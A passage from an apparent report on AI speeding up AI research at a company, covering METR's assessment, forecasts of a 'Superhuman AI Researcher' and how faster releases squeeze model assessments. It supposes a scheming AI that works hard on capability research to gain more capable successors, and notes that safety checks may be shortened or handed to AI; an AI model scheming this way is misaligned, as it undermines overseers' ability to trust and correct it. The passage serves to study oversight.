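| Pace of model improvement | The company's earlier pace | How soon the company will face the decision |

None of these studies and measures compares AI working alone with people and AI working together, which is the choice a company faces when it considers removing the people. Lifland and colleagues come closer with a milestone they call the Superhuman AI Researcher. An AI reaches it roughly when a company would rather rely on AI with no human researchers than have the world's best human team with no AI. After METR's assessment, they all forecast that this will probably happen in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. Even then, a company might do better by keeping some of its people alongside the AI.

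Rapid acceleration is good evidence that AI has become capable. Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz, so METR's figure should make people expect capable AI researchers sooner. Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that the figure also counts against the view that a shortage of computing power for experiments would prevent any large speedup, although the shortage could still limit the speedup later.

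Acceleration is much weaker evidence about trust. A scheming AI that wanted more capable successors would have good reason to work hard on capability research, so its company would speed up too. Honest mistakes in safety research can also go unnoticed while the models' scores keep rising.

Faster progress also leaves less time to check each model. Suppose a company needs four months to assess a new model. If new models arrive every six months, it has two months to spare, but if they arrive every three, it must run assessments in parallel, shorten them or let AI do more of them. Each option makes the assessments harder to trust when the company most depends on them.

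It remains unknown whether safety work at Anthropic has sped up as much as capability work. METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing power between the two, but Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR reached a conclusion. Computing power would measure only effort. To measure results, a company could repeat a planted-flaw test every few months, with its staff using their AI tools. If output doubled from 100 flawed papers to 200 while the share caught fell from 95% to 85%, the number missed would rise from 5 to 30.
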